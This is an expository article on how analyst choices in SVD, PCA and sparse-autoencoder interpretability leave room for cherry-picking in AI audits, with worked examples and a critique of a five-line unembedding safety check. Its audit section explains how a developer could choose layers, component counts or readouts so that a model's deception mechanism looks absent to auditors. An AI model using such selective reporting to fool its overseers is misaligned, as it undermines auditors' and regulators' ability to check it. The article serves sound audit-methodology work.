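# Analyst choices in deterministic interpretability methods and the room they leave for cherry-picking in AI audits

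## Training-free decompositions and the audit setting

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network. An automatic training process, rather than a programmer, sets the billions of numerical weights in a large language model. To make sense of them, researchers split the weights, or the activations (the intermediate values the model computes for a given text), into simpler parts and then try to say what each part does. This split is called a decomposition. Many of the best-known methods produce the decomposition by training a second neural network on the first. Others use a fixed calculation from linear algebra, so they are training-free and deterministic, meaning that the same inputs and settings always give the same output.

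Deterministic results appeal to anyone checking someone else's work, because a second person who reruns the calculation should get the same numbers. But the analyst still chooses the matrix, the scaling, how many parts to keep and how to describe each part in words. These choices matter most when the analyst has a stake in the answer, as an AI company does when it presents evidence about its own model to an auditor.

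### Inside a transformer

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which revise these vectors in a stack of layers. The residual stream is the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two blocks, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). If h is the vector that enters a layer, then, in the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, the layer computes

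h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ on to the next layer. The formulas leave out a rescaling step called layer normalization.

Attention moves information between token positions through several parallel heads, each with four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much each position draws on the others, and the value and output matrices determine what information the head moves. Analysts often multiply the value and output matrices and study the product, the OV matrix, as a single map from the residual stream back to itself.

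The MLP works on each position separately:

MLP(h) = W₂ φ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ expands the vector to a larger number of neurons, φ is a simple nonlinear function, W₂ brings the result back to d numbers, and b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets. Because every block adds its output to the stream, the final vector is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the blocks. This lets an analyst examine what each matrix contributes, one at a time.

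After the last layer comes the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the final vector by this matrix gives every token a score, or logit, and the model turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The same multiplication offers a cheap way to put words to an internal direction. The analyst applies the unembedding to the direction itself and lists the tokens with the highest scores, which gives a token readout. (The logit lens works on this principle, while the newer Jacobian lens replaces the direct multiplication with an averaged effect on the output.)

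Google's Gemma-2-2B is a small model by present standards, but its weight matrices are too large for anyone to read directly. It has 26 layers with seven weight matrices each, 182 in all, according to *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026). In each layer, the matrix that carries the MLP's output back to the residual stream has 2,304 rows and 9,216 columns, or about 21 million entries.

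### SVD and PCA

The singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks any matrix W into an ordered sum of very simple matrices:

W = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors v₁, v₂, … all have length one and stand at right angles to each other, and so do u₁, u₂, …. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are never negative. Applying W to an input x gives

Wx = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

Each term takes the component of x along an input direction v, multiplies it by a strength σ, and places the result along an output direction u.

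The SVD of the matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) can be computed from WᵀW, which has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). The eigenvalues of WᵀW are 45 and 5, and their square roots are the singular values of W, σ₁ ≈ 6.71 and σ₂ ≈ 2.24. The input directions are v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and v₂ = (1, −1)/√2. Dividing each Wv by its σ gives the output directions u₁ = (1, 3)/√10 and u₂ = (3, −1)/√10. The first term of the sum, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5). The second, σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ, has rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and the two add up to exactly W. An analyst who keeps only the first term retains 45/(45 + 5) = 90 percent of the sum of W's squared entries, and no other matrix built from a single pair of directions comes closer to W. Keeping only the k terms with the largest singular values is called rank truncation.

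We can add a toy vocabulary of three tokens, "sea", "red" and "run", with unembedding rows (1, 2), (2, −1) and (−1, 1). If we ignore the common factor √10, the output direction (1, 3) gives these tokens scores of 7, −1 and 2, so its readout begins with "sea". The direction (3, −1) gives them 1, 7 and −4, so its readout begins with "red". An analyst would report that this matrix writes something about the sea and, more weakly, something about redness.

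Authors differ on whether they call the u or the v vectors the input side. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which applies SVD to attention heads in the image-and-text model CLIP, treats the u vectors as the directions a head reads from and the v vectors as those it writes to. The mathematics is the same, except that the input vector multiplies the matrix from the other side.

Principal component analysis (PCA) does for activations what SVD does for weights. The analyst runs the model on some text, collects activation vectors h₁ to hₙ from one place in the network, subtracts their mean m, and forms the covariance matrix

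C = (1/n) [(h₁ − m)(h₁ − m)ᵀ + … + (hₙ − m)(hₙ − m)ᵀ]

The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, ordered by eigenvalue, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the activations along that direction. If C had the rows (25, 20) and (20, 25), the arithmetic above would carry over, and the first component would be (1, 1)/√2, with 90 percent of the variance. Unlike SVD of a weight matrix, PCA needs text, so its result depends on which text the analyst supplies.

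PCA is quick and stable, but the directions of greatest variance may not have a clear meaning, and PCA forces its directions to be perpendicular even though the underlying concepts may overlap. Barez and colleagues cite a recent benchmark in which PCA did worse than most alternatives at both detecting concepts and steering a model's behaviour, though elsewhere it has sometimes beaten trained methods at locating where a model handles a task.

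### The trained alternative

The usual competitor is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It is a second network with an encoder, which turns an activation h into a long list of feature values z, and a decoder, which rebuilds an approximation ĥ from them. Training adjusts both by gradient descent, a long series of small corrections, to make

‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖z‖₁

as small as possible on average over a large body of text. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second is the sum of the sizes of the feature values, and it pushes most of them to zero, so that a handful of active features accounts for any one activation. The analyst sets α, which governs the trade-off.

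The main attraction of an SAE is that it can have many more features than the residual stream has dimensions. Models appear to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, and SVD and PCA can't return more directions than there are dimensions. But an SAE has to be trained, with settings to tune and a random starting point, and Barez and colleagues report that a different random seed can produce a substantially different set of features from the same data.

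### From token clusters to detector-effector units

In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black, working at the AI company Conjecture, took the SVD of attention and MLP matrices in OpenAI's GPT-2 models and passed the singular vectors through the unembedding. Many of the resulting token lists had an obvious theme. For example, one attention head in GPT-2-medium had separate directions for writing, recordings and newspapers. Random matrices did not produce such themes. Millidge and Black estimated that 70 to 80 percent of the top 50 directions in the later layers made sense to a human reader.

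That estimate already involved much judgement. Millidge and Black counted a direction as meaningful when roughly 70 to 80 percent of its top tokens fitted one theme, and they labelled 960 directions by hand. In the hand labels, the share of meaningful directions fell as the singular values got weaker. When GPT-3 did the labelling, the share stayed roughly level over the first 30 directions. They pointed out this mismatch themselves. They also found that deleting a direction about fire made the model less likely to produce "fire" where the prompt called for it, but deleting a single direction seldom changed the model's overall behaviour.

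Later work moved from themes towards mechanisms. *Beyond Components* (2025) explained how a model carries out a task in terms of individual singular directions rather than whole attention heads or layers. The fullest statement of the training-free approach is Xue and Andrzejak's *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026). The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted it as a spotlight paper, a label for the top 2.2 percent of 23,918 submissions, according to Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026).

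Xue and Andrzejak use SVD to split the weight matrices of the MLP blocks into sums of terms, and treat each term as a detector-effector unit. The detector is a singular vector that responds to a pattern in the input. Its response sets the strength of a coupled effector vector, which carries the meaning of the output. A second procedure, Subspace Contribution Analysis, measures each unit's direct contribution to a given prediction. Xue and Andrzejak report that, across the GPT-2 family, the combined method finds the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that need training.

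They object to trained proxies because a proxy only approximates the model, so an analyst may end up explaining the approximation, and because training one takes a lot of computing. Figures that Barez and colleagues give for cross-layer transcoders, trained networks that stand in for all of a model's MLP blocks at once, support both objections. In one 18-layer model, replacing all the MLP blocks left the top prediction unchanged on only about half of the test prompts. Training a set of transcoders for Gemma-2-9B took roughly 3,844 H100 GPU-hours, although the set only has to be trained once and can be used in many later analyses.

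The approximation argument needs a closer look because many decompositions are exact. The toy matrix above is also the sum of two matrices, each of which keeps one column of W and sets the other to zero, and this decomposition reproduces W as exactly as the SVD does. Its output directions are (3, 4) and (0, 5). The token scores are 11, 2 and 1 for the first and 10, −5 and 5 for the second, so both readouts begin with "sea", and "red" drops out of the interpretation. Manvi and Tajreen make the general point in their own tests that the relation between a singular vector's trigger and its output holds by construction, so confirming it cannot distinguish a direction the model uses from one it does not.

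A decomposition that is faithful to the weights may therefore still have parts that mean nothing. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) notes that several studies of attention matrices assumed, without sound justification, that singular vectors reveal a model's features, and it investigates when and why the two align.

### Defensible choices

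Psychologists use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the defensible choices that an analyst can vary until a wanted result appears. Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn popularized the term in 2011, and a later checklist lists 34 such choices in an ordinary psychological study, from the framing of the hypothesis to the write-up.

Suppose a bus company changes a route and wants to know whether the journey has become quicker. On five mornings before the change, the trip took 30, 31, 32, 33 and 34 minutes. On five mornings afterwards, it took 28, 29, 30, 31 and 62, the last because of an accident. The new route is slower by the mean, which rose from 32 minutes to 36, but faster by the median, which fell from 32 to 30. Without the morning of the accident, the new mean is 29.5, which makes the route faster still. All three analyses are defensible, and anyone who repeats them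 will get the same results, so the company could publish only the median without making an arithmetical error.

In interpretability, a specification is one complete set of such choices: the normalization, the basis, the layer, the number of components, the reference data or model, and the rule for what to report. Cherry-picking means running or considering several specifications and reporting the one that suits the reporter. An analyst can do this without bad faith, by adjusting a method while the results look wrong and stopping when they look right.

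Manvi and Tajreen's experiments on Gemma-2-2B show that results can depend heavily on a setting most readers would never think to ask about. They compared two ways of applying training-free SVD to the same weights, either to a whole matrix or to separate blocks of its columns, and allowed each the same number of directions. Their score was the share of a matrix's actual output, on ordinary text, that falls along a typical direction, minus the share along a random one. For the MLP output matrix in layer 12, the blocks scored 0.122 and the whole matrix 0.015, while in layer 25 both scored 0.013.

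Manvi and Tajreen's headline result is that all 182 matrices pass their tests. For each matrix, the program tries several block widths and keeps the best trial that passes. Two of the seven matrix types fail in their raw form but pass when the program replaces them with versions that reflect how the model uses them on real text. They disclose and explain these choices, but someone who saw only "182 out of 182" would have a very different idea of how hard the test was.

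### Who sees what in an audit

An AI audit is a systematic evaluation of a system against claims, expectations or standards. It involves a developer, an auditor and often a regulator. The developer holds the weights and, in the case considered here, runs the decomposition. The auditor examines the developer's claims. The regulator, who may see only the auditor's summary, decides whether to act. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) stresses that an audit produces information, which others must understand and use to hold anyone to account. Auditors can work inside or outside the company, and their independence affects how far others can rely on their findings. He suggests using "evaluation" or "assurance" instead of "audit" when a product team examines its own product.

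An auditor's access can range from the model's answers alone to its full weights and training records. Interpretability evidence would typically be a table of directions with their token readouts, perhaps with the code that produced it. The auditor can check that the code produces the table, but neither one records the specifications that the developer tried and dropped.

Which specifications a developer would want to drop depends on the claim. Suppose each specification gives a score for how strongly some mechanism shows up in the model. A developer who wants to show that the model has no mechanism for deceiving its users does best to report the specification with the lowest score, such as one that uses a layer where little happens, few components, or an insensitive readout. To show instead that a mechanism for refusing dangerous requests has survived an update, the developer would report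 the highest score. An auditor who assumes that cherry-picking always inflates results will miss the first case. Critics of a developer can cherry-pick in the opposite direction.

Claims that a model lacks a capability are especially important because behavioural tests can confirm only that a capability is present. Barez and colleagues make this point and list verifying absence among the purposes for which mechanistic methods are most needed. However, the reliability of a finding of absence depends on how well the search was done.

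*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) proposes taking the SVD of the unembedding as a standard safety check before a model's release. The method needs five lines of code and no text. For each model, Miyashita read the top 20 tokens of each of the first 30 singular vectors. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, several vectors had top tokens he judged unfit to print, both before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. He found none in Gemma-2-2B. Gemma's unembedding has 2,304 singular vectors and 256,000 tokens, so the clean result covers 1.3 percent of the vectors and at most 600 tokens. It also covers only one end of each vector, since the code lists the highest-scoring tokens and not the lowest. Millidge and Black had read both ends because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary.

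The Qwen finding stands whatever the unread vectors contain, although a cluster of offensive tokens in the unembedding does not establish that the model will produce them. The Gemma finding could change if someone read a thirty-first vector. Nothing suggests that Miyashita picked 30 and 20 to make Gemma look good, and he states both numbers. But a developer with a release date to meet could pick them for that purpose, publish the code, and invite anyone to confirm that it returns the same clean lists every time. With an SAE, the developer could also try several random seeds. A fixed calculation removes that option, but it may not leave the developer with much less to choose.

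## What determinism guarantees and what it leaves to the analyst

Three properties of a calculation are easy to confuse. A calculation is repeatable if the same inputs and settings always give the same output. It is unique if only one output fits the definition of what the analyst wants to find. It is fully specified if the instructions leave the analyst nothing to decide.

A calculator that always returns 3 when asked for a number whose square is 9 gives a repeatable answer, but not a unique one, because −3 is also correct. The bus company's question about its new route was not fully specified, because it left open whether to compare means or medians.

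Determinism guarantees only repeatability. A deterministic method such as SVD can still have several correct answers, of which the software returns one, and can depend on settings that the analyst picks.

### Signs and ties

Reversing both directions in a term of an SVD leaves the term as it was:

σuvᵀ = σ(−u)(−v)ᵀ

The toy matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) had output directions proportional to (1, 3) and (3, −1), and their readouts began with "sea" and "red". The reversed directions, (−1, −3) and (−3, 1), belong to an equally correct SVD of the same matrix. The first reversed direction gives "sea", "red" and "run" scores of −7, 1 and −2, so its readout begins with "red". The second gives them scores of −1, −7 and 4, so its readout begins with "run". An analyst whose software returned these signs would report that the matrix is about redness and running. In the first readout, "sea" has the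 largest score in absolute value but would be at the bottom of the list, which few people print in full.

PCA has the same ambiguity, because an eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector. According to the PyTorch manual page for *torch.linalg.svd*, the function Miyashita uses in his safety check, different machines and software may return different singular vectors for this reason.

Equal singular values allow more freedom. Suppose that σ₁ and σ₂ both equal σ, and let R be any rotation in two dimensions, so that RRᵀ is the identity matrix. Then

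σ[u₁ u₂][v₁ v₂]ᵀ = σ([u₁ u₂]R)([v₁ v₂]R)ᵀ

An analyst can therefore rotate the two output directions by any angle, rotate the two input directions by the same angle, and still have a valid SVD. The matrix determines the plane each pair spans, but not the axes within it.

Exact ties are rare in trained models. Near-ties are common, and they make the directions fragile. Consider two matrices:

A, with rows (3.01, 0) and (0, 2.99)

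B, with rows (3, 0.01) and (0.01, 3)

Corresponding entries of A and B differ by at most 0.01, and both matrices have the singular values 3.01 and 2.99, so the singular values alone cannot distinguish them. But A has the output directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), while B has (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, which are 45 degrees away. In the toy vocabulary, the readout of the strongest direction begins with "red" for A and "sea" for B.

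### How far a small change can turn a direction

Davis and Kahan proved a limit on this turning in 1970. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, gave a version that is easier to apply. Let C be a symmetric matrix, such as the covariance matrix in PCA, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and let Ĉ be a slightly changed copy. If θ is the angle between the j-th eigenvector of C and the j-th eigenvector of Ĉ, then

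sin θ ≤ 2‖Ĉ − C‖ / min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁)

The numerator is the size of the change, meaning the most that Ĉ − C can stretch a vector of length one. The denominator is the distance from λⱼ to the nearest other eigenvalue. A direction is therefore stable when the change is small compared with this gap. If the gap shrinks by a factor of ten, the same change can move the direction about ten times as far.

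Wedin extended the theorem to singular vectors in 1972. In the version of Yu and colleagues, if E is the change to a matrix W, then

sin θ ≤ 2(2σ₁ + ‖E‖)‖E‖ / min(σⱼ₋₁² − σⱼ², σⱼ² − σⱼ₊₁²)

This holds for the input directions and for the output directions. For the strongest direction, only the gap below it counts.

The change from A to B has size 0.014. For A, the theorem's bound on the sine of the angle is about 1.4. A sine never exceeds 1, so this bound doesn't limit the angle. The toy matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has squared singular values of 45 and 5, so a change of the same size gives a bound of 0.0095, and its directions can turn by at most about half a degree.

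The bound is an upper limit. A wide gap guarantees that a direction will move little, but a narrow gap does not mean that it will move a lot, because the movement also depends on the direction of the change to the matrix. The theorem also covers groups of directions. If two singular values are nearly equal but far from all the others, the plane spanned by their directions is stable, although the directions themselves can rotate within it.

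Ties also affect whether singular vectors can identify what a model represents. Franco and colleagues built a toy model whose true features they could see, and trained an attention head to respond to 20 pairs of those features. The head's singular vectors lined up with the features, but each pair had a different target strength, in equal steps from 26 down to 7, and the singular values followed these strengths. Two equally strong pairs would have produced nearly equal singular values, leaving the SVD little basis for telling the pairs apart.

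### The same code on another machine

Even a deterministic computation is repeatable only under certain conditions. NVIDIA's *cuSOLVER API Reference*, the manual for a library that computes SVDs on graphics processors, defines a function as deterministic if it gives results identical to the last bit for the same inputs, hardware and software. Different hardware or software can add numbers in a different order, which can change the sum because computers round after every step. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each result rounds back to 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The library is deterministic by default, but users can switch on a faster mode that is not.

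PyTorch also has several ways to compute an SVD. On a CPU, it uses a divide-and-conquer routine. On a GPU, it uses a different routine by default, but the user can request an approximate method that suits very tall or very wide matrices. An unembedding is one such matrix, with hundreds of thousands of rows and a few thousand columns.

Rounding alone is unlikely to change an interpretation. Miyashita computes with 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits, so rounding acts like a very small change to the matrix. By the bounds above, it should turn a direction noticeably only where two singular values are nearly equal. The signs, however, are undetermined no matter how far apart the singular values are. An auditor who reruns a developer's code on other hardware could therefore get different token lists from identical weights, even if neither of them has made a mistake. A written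 convention would prevent this, such as requiring the entry with the largest absolute value in each output vector to be positive. The analyst could also read the tokens at both ends of each direction.

### What disappears with the random seed

Training-free methods completely remove one source of variation, the random starting point of training. For an SAE, a number called the seed determines that starting point, and an analyst who publishes the seed can make the training repeatable too, at least on the same machine. But no seed is more correct than any other, so an analyst can pick the seed whose result they prefer and never have to defend the choice.

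Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much depends on it. They trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changed only the seed, and matched each feature of one SAE with a feature of the other. A feature counted as shared if its encoder vector and its decoder vector both led to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

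Two SAEs trained on the same MLP block of Pythia-160M, a small research model, shared 42 percent of their 32,768 features. Two SAEs trained on Meta's larger Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30 percent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia block, about 35 percent of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it was active. The closest match in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. An analyst who searched only the second SAE for the citation feature could easily have concluded that the model did not represent the concept.

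Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared 96 SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar one. The average feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other SAEs, but few features were close to that average. About 52 percent reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and about 10 percent in at most 5 percent. These figures are hard to compare with those of Paulo and Belrose because the models, SAE sizes and matching rules all differ.

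More training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off near 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE made a larger difference. These were TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest feature values and set the rest to zero. The older type, which penalizes the total size of the feature values, had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less well. Its best version in the comparison explained 86 percent of the variance in the activations, against 89 percent for the main TopK version.

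Unstable features also affected the model's predictions less. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because the unstable ones are active less often, but deleting the stable ones still did more harm.

They then analyzed the unstable features as a group, using SVD to find the strongest directions among the decoder vectors of all the unstable features in one SAE. They tested how well these directions described the unstable features of another SAE, and found that they worked almost as well as that SAE's own strongest directions. The unstable features from different runs spanned roughly the same subspace, although the individual feature directions within it differed.

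Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen in an experiment with artificial data. They created 100 features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features they learned in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

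SVD has a similar ambiguity when singular values tie. Retraining an SAE with a second seed exposes the problem because the axes change, but SVD software normally returns the same axes on every run. An analyst who reruns it may therefore mistake the axes for a fact about the model. To find out which directions are fragile, the analyst would have to change the matrix slightly and recompute the SVD.

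A fixed calculation can also remove some of the seed dependence in SAEs. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much deleting each one worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, far more than among 50 features picked at random. They traced this to a few extremely large activation values, which put 97 percent of GPT-2's activation variance on the first principal component. Each SAE had built that direction from a different mixture of features.

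PCA finds such a direction reliably because its eigenvalue is far larger than the next. When Delisle and Tan removed the component before training and added it back afterwards, the share of top-50 features that recurred in the affected models rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent, but the share across all features stayed between 44 and 68 percent.

A developer could therefore train several SAEs and present one that happens to lack an awkward feature. To get a different result from an SVD, the developer would have to change the specification, and an auditor can at least ask about that change.

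### Miyashita's five lines

Miyashita's pre-release check is a good test of how much a short deterministic program leaves open. He asks standards bodies and regulators to consider it as a basis for requirements on auditing training data, and a regulator who adopted the idea would have to decide exactly what to require.

The unembedding has one row per token, so each output vector has one entry per token, and sorting the entries gives a token readout directly. Besides Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, Miyashita examined GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI. The readout for its strongest vector consists of punctuation and common words such as "and" and "the". Several later vectors have clear themes, such as software terms or words in capitals from technical specifications.

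Gemma's strongest vector lists English words printed with the long s, a letter that resembles an f, so "myself" looks like "myfelf". Miyashita infers that Google trained Gemma on a large volume of digitized old books, which seems plausible. In Qwen, the most coherent vectors list Korean characters, while most others mix unrelated languages and subjects. Only Qwen's lists contained vocabulary he judged unfit to print. He withheld those lists but offered them to researchers on request.

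The table shows what each line of the program does and what it settles.

| Line | What it does | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Convert the unembedding to 32-bit numbers and compute its SVD | Uses the raw matrix, without subtracting the average row or including the gain of the final normalization. Leaves the signs to the software. |
| 3 | Goes through the first n vectors | n = 30 |
| 4 | Picks the k largest entries of each vector | k = 20, from the positive end only |
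| 5 | Turns the token numbers into text | Drops the scores and leaves the verdict to a human reader |

The model multiplies each coordinate of the final vector by a learned factor, called the gain, before the unembedding. Miyashita mentions this rescaling but decomposes the matrix without it. Including the gain or subtracting the matrix's average row can change every direction the program prints.

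Miyashita did not read the negative ends of the vectors, which affects one of his conclusions. In the base version of Qwen, before its assistant training, the tokens listed for the second vector are brackets. In the assistant version, they are words from several languages. Miyashita concludes that the later training reorganized the unembedding. But if brackets lie at one end of the vector and words at the other, a change of sign between the two runs would produce the same lists without reorganization. He compares the token lists and a score computed from them, which cannot separate the two explanations. The cosine similarity between the old and new vectors would help, since a value near −1 would indicate a flipped sign.

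Near-ties between singular values are another possible explanation. Miyashita cites the Davis–Kahan theorem to explain why later training leaves the dominant vectors largely in place. The argument works well for Qwen's first vector, whose singular value of 135.43 is almost six times the next. But from the second vector to the twentieth, the singular values fall only from 22.88 to 14.31, an average step of less than 0.5. A modest change to the matrix could blend neighbouring vectors in this range or swap their order.

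Gemma has a closer pair in its 12th and 13th singular values, which are 39.01 and 38.86. If we scale up the example of A and B, a suitably aimed change of size 0.11, less than 0.03 percent of Gemma's largest singular value, would turn these two directions by 45 degrees. Miyashita read both vectors, so a turn would only blend two lists he had already seen. A near-tie between the 30th and 31st singular values would matter more, because it could move tokens into or out of the part he read. He publishes only the first 20 singular values, so readers would have to compute that gap themselves.

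The limit of 20 tokens can hide how much two vectors differ. Gemma's fifth and sixth vectors share 10 of the 15 top tokens that Miyashita prints for each, nearly all of them fragments of old-fashioned spelling. Yet the two vectors are perpendicular, so tokens with opposite signs in the two vectors must cancel the shared tokens' positive contributions to the dot product. The printed lists leave out most of what distinguishes the vectors.

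The number of tokens may also have affected one of his scores. Miyashita measures how coherent a list is by averaging the cosine similarity between the unembedding rows of its tokens. For the strongest vector of GPT-OSS-120B, the main text gives a score of 0.30 and the appendix gives 0.41. He does not explain the difference, but the most likely reason is that the appendix uses 15 tokens instead of 20.

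The verdict rests on a reader's judgement. Miyashita gives no written criterion for unfit vocabulary and mentions no second reader, though he acknowledges that cultures and legal systems differ over what counts as harmful. He suggests using low coherence scores to select tokens for closer human inspection, and Qwen's troubling lists scored below 0.20. But so did 12 of the first 20 vectors of GPT-OSS-120B, in which he reported no such content, so a low score is weak evidence that the content is harmful.

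None of the later analyses tests how the safety verdict depends on these settings. The comparison of base and assistant versions changes the model and keeps the settings. The appendix prints fewer vectors and fewer tokens than the main analysis used. The nearest thing to a variation is a separate search for glitch tokens, vocabulary entries that a model hardly met in training and that can make it behave erratically. For each token t, Miyashita computes

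score(t) = σ₁|u₁(t)| + σ₂|u₂(t)| + … + σ_d|u_d(t)|

where uᵢ(t) is the entry for that token in the i-th vector. He flags tokens whose score is more than two standard deviations below the average. The absolute values make the signs irrelevant, and the sum runs over all d vectors instead of 30, although rotating a tied pair would still change it.

In GPT-OSS-120B, this search found a dense cluster of Chinese gambling and lottery spam. Whether such spam belongs in a safety report is again a matter of judgement, and Miyashita treats it only as a sign of glitch tokens. The five-line check was unlikely to find the spam because it prints only the largest entries in the strongest vectors, and a token with a very low score has small entries in all of those vectors.

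## Normalization, basis and the choice of readout

Two analysts who agree on the model, the layer and the formula for the SVD can still describe the resulting directions in different words. Before the calculation, each decides whether to subtract an average, how to scale the coordinates, which neighbouring parameters to merge into the matrix, and how much of the network to treat as one matrix. Afterwards, each chooses how to turn the directions into words. Some of these decisions follow from how a transformer works, others are conventions, and a few depend on which option happened to give better results.

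### Centring

An analyst can skip PCA's first step, subtracting the mean, and decompose the raw activations. The difference is large when the activations share a big constant part, as these four do:

(10, 1), (10, −1), (10, 2), (10, −2)

The squared entries of the four activations add up to 410, of which 400 comes from the first coordinate, so the top direction without centring is (1, 0). In the toy vocabulary, this direction gives "sea", "red" and "run" scores of 1, 2 and −1, so its readout begins with "red". The mean of the activations is (10, 0). After the analyst subtracts it, the first coordinate is zero everywhere and the top direction is (0, 1). The scores are now 2, −1 and 1, so the readout begins with "sea".

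Whether to centre activations depends on the question. Centring is right when the analyst wants to know how activations differ from one text to another, since a constant part is then irrelevant, but in a comparison of two models the constant part may be the finding. For example, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), one of several methods compared in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), takes a fine-tuned model's average activation on ordinary text, subtracts the original model's average on the same text, and turns the difference into tokens. Centring each model's activations beforehand would make both averages zero, so their difference would be zero too.

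The reason to centre is stronger for the unembedding. Subtracting the average row from every row shifts all the logits by the same amount, and the model's probabilities depend only on differences between logits. The average row therefore has no effect on predictions, but it can still shape the strongest singular directions.

Centring can leave a dominant direction in place. Delisle and Tan measured ten language models and found that, in the middle layers, the first principal component accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance after centring. The extreme activation values behind this often occur at the first token of a text. Dropping that token cut the component's share from 97 percent to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7 percent. An analyst who routinely drops the first token would therefore change the results for Llama-3.1-8B substantially and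 those for Qwen-2.5-7B very little.

The model uses these extreme values to direct attention, so they are not noise. But they can greatly inflate a summary statistic. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but failed to explain 33 percent of the variance outside the first component. A developer could report only the first figure without saying anything false.

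### Rescaling the coordinates

Suppose the covariance matrix of centred activations has rows (9, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Its eigenvalues are 9.1 and 0.9. The top direction is proportional to (9, 1), about 6 degrees from the first axis, and holds 91 percent of the variance. Along this direction, "sea", "red" and "run" score 11, 17 and −8, so "red" comes first in the readout.

Standardizing divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, here 3 and 1. The covariance matrix then has rows (1, 0.3) and (0.3, 1). Its top direction is (1, 1), at 45 degrees, with 65 percent of the variance, and the readout begins with "sea". With two coordinates, any positive correlation gives exactly 45 degrees after standardizing, so the angle does not indicate how strongly they are correlated.

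The direction (1, 1) is also in the rescaled coordinates, so the analyst has to decide how to convert it to the original ones. Multiplying by the standard deviations gives (3, 1), the change in the original activation that goes with the component. Dividing by them gives a direction proportional to (1, 3), the detector that measures the component in an original activation. With (3, 1), "sea" and "red" tie at 5 points each. With (1, 3), "sea" gets 7 points, "run" 2 and "red" −1. If a report mentions only "PCA on standardized activations", readers can't tell which of the three readouts the analyst used.

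Statisticians standardize coordinates that have different units, such as centimetres and kilograms, because otherwise the result would depend on the choice of unit. The coordinates of the residual stream have no units, so standardizing them is mostly a convention, although it can stop a few extreme coordinates from dominating the rest. Rescaling each activation vector as a whole is better justified, because every block of a transformer normalizes the vector before using it.

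This second kind of rescaling can greatly change the result of an evaluation. For one of OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, Delisle and Tan compared the share of variance left unexplained outside the first component with the share left unexplained overall. The share outside the first component was 10.9 times the overall share on the original activations, but only 1.03 times after centring and normalizing each token's activation, as OpenAI does before encoding.

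Whitening goes further than standardizing by rescaling the activations so that every direction has the same variance. PCA on fully whitened activations is pointless because all the eigenvalues are equal. Whitening activations for an SAE can help or hurt, depending on the measure. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it lowered the error outside the first component by 39.4 percent but multiplied the total error by 2.4.

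### Folding the norm and the biases into the weights

A transformer block does not apply its matrices to the residual stream directly. It first applies layer normalization:

norm(h) = g ⊙ (h − h̄)/s + c

Here h̄ is the average of the entries of h, s is their standard deviation, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The gain g and the offset c are learned. If the block then applies a matrix W with bias b, the result is

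W norm(h) + b = W diag(g)(h − h̄)/s + (Wc + b)

where diag(g) is the matrix with g on its diagonal. Folding means replacing W with W diag(g) and b with Wc + b. The model computes the same thing as before, but the new matrix acts on the residual stream itself.

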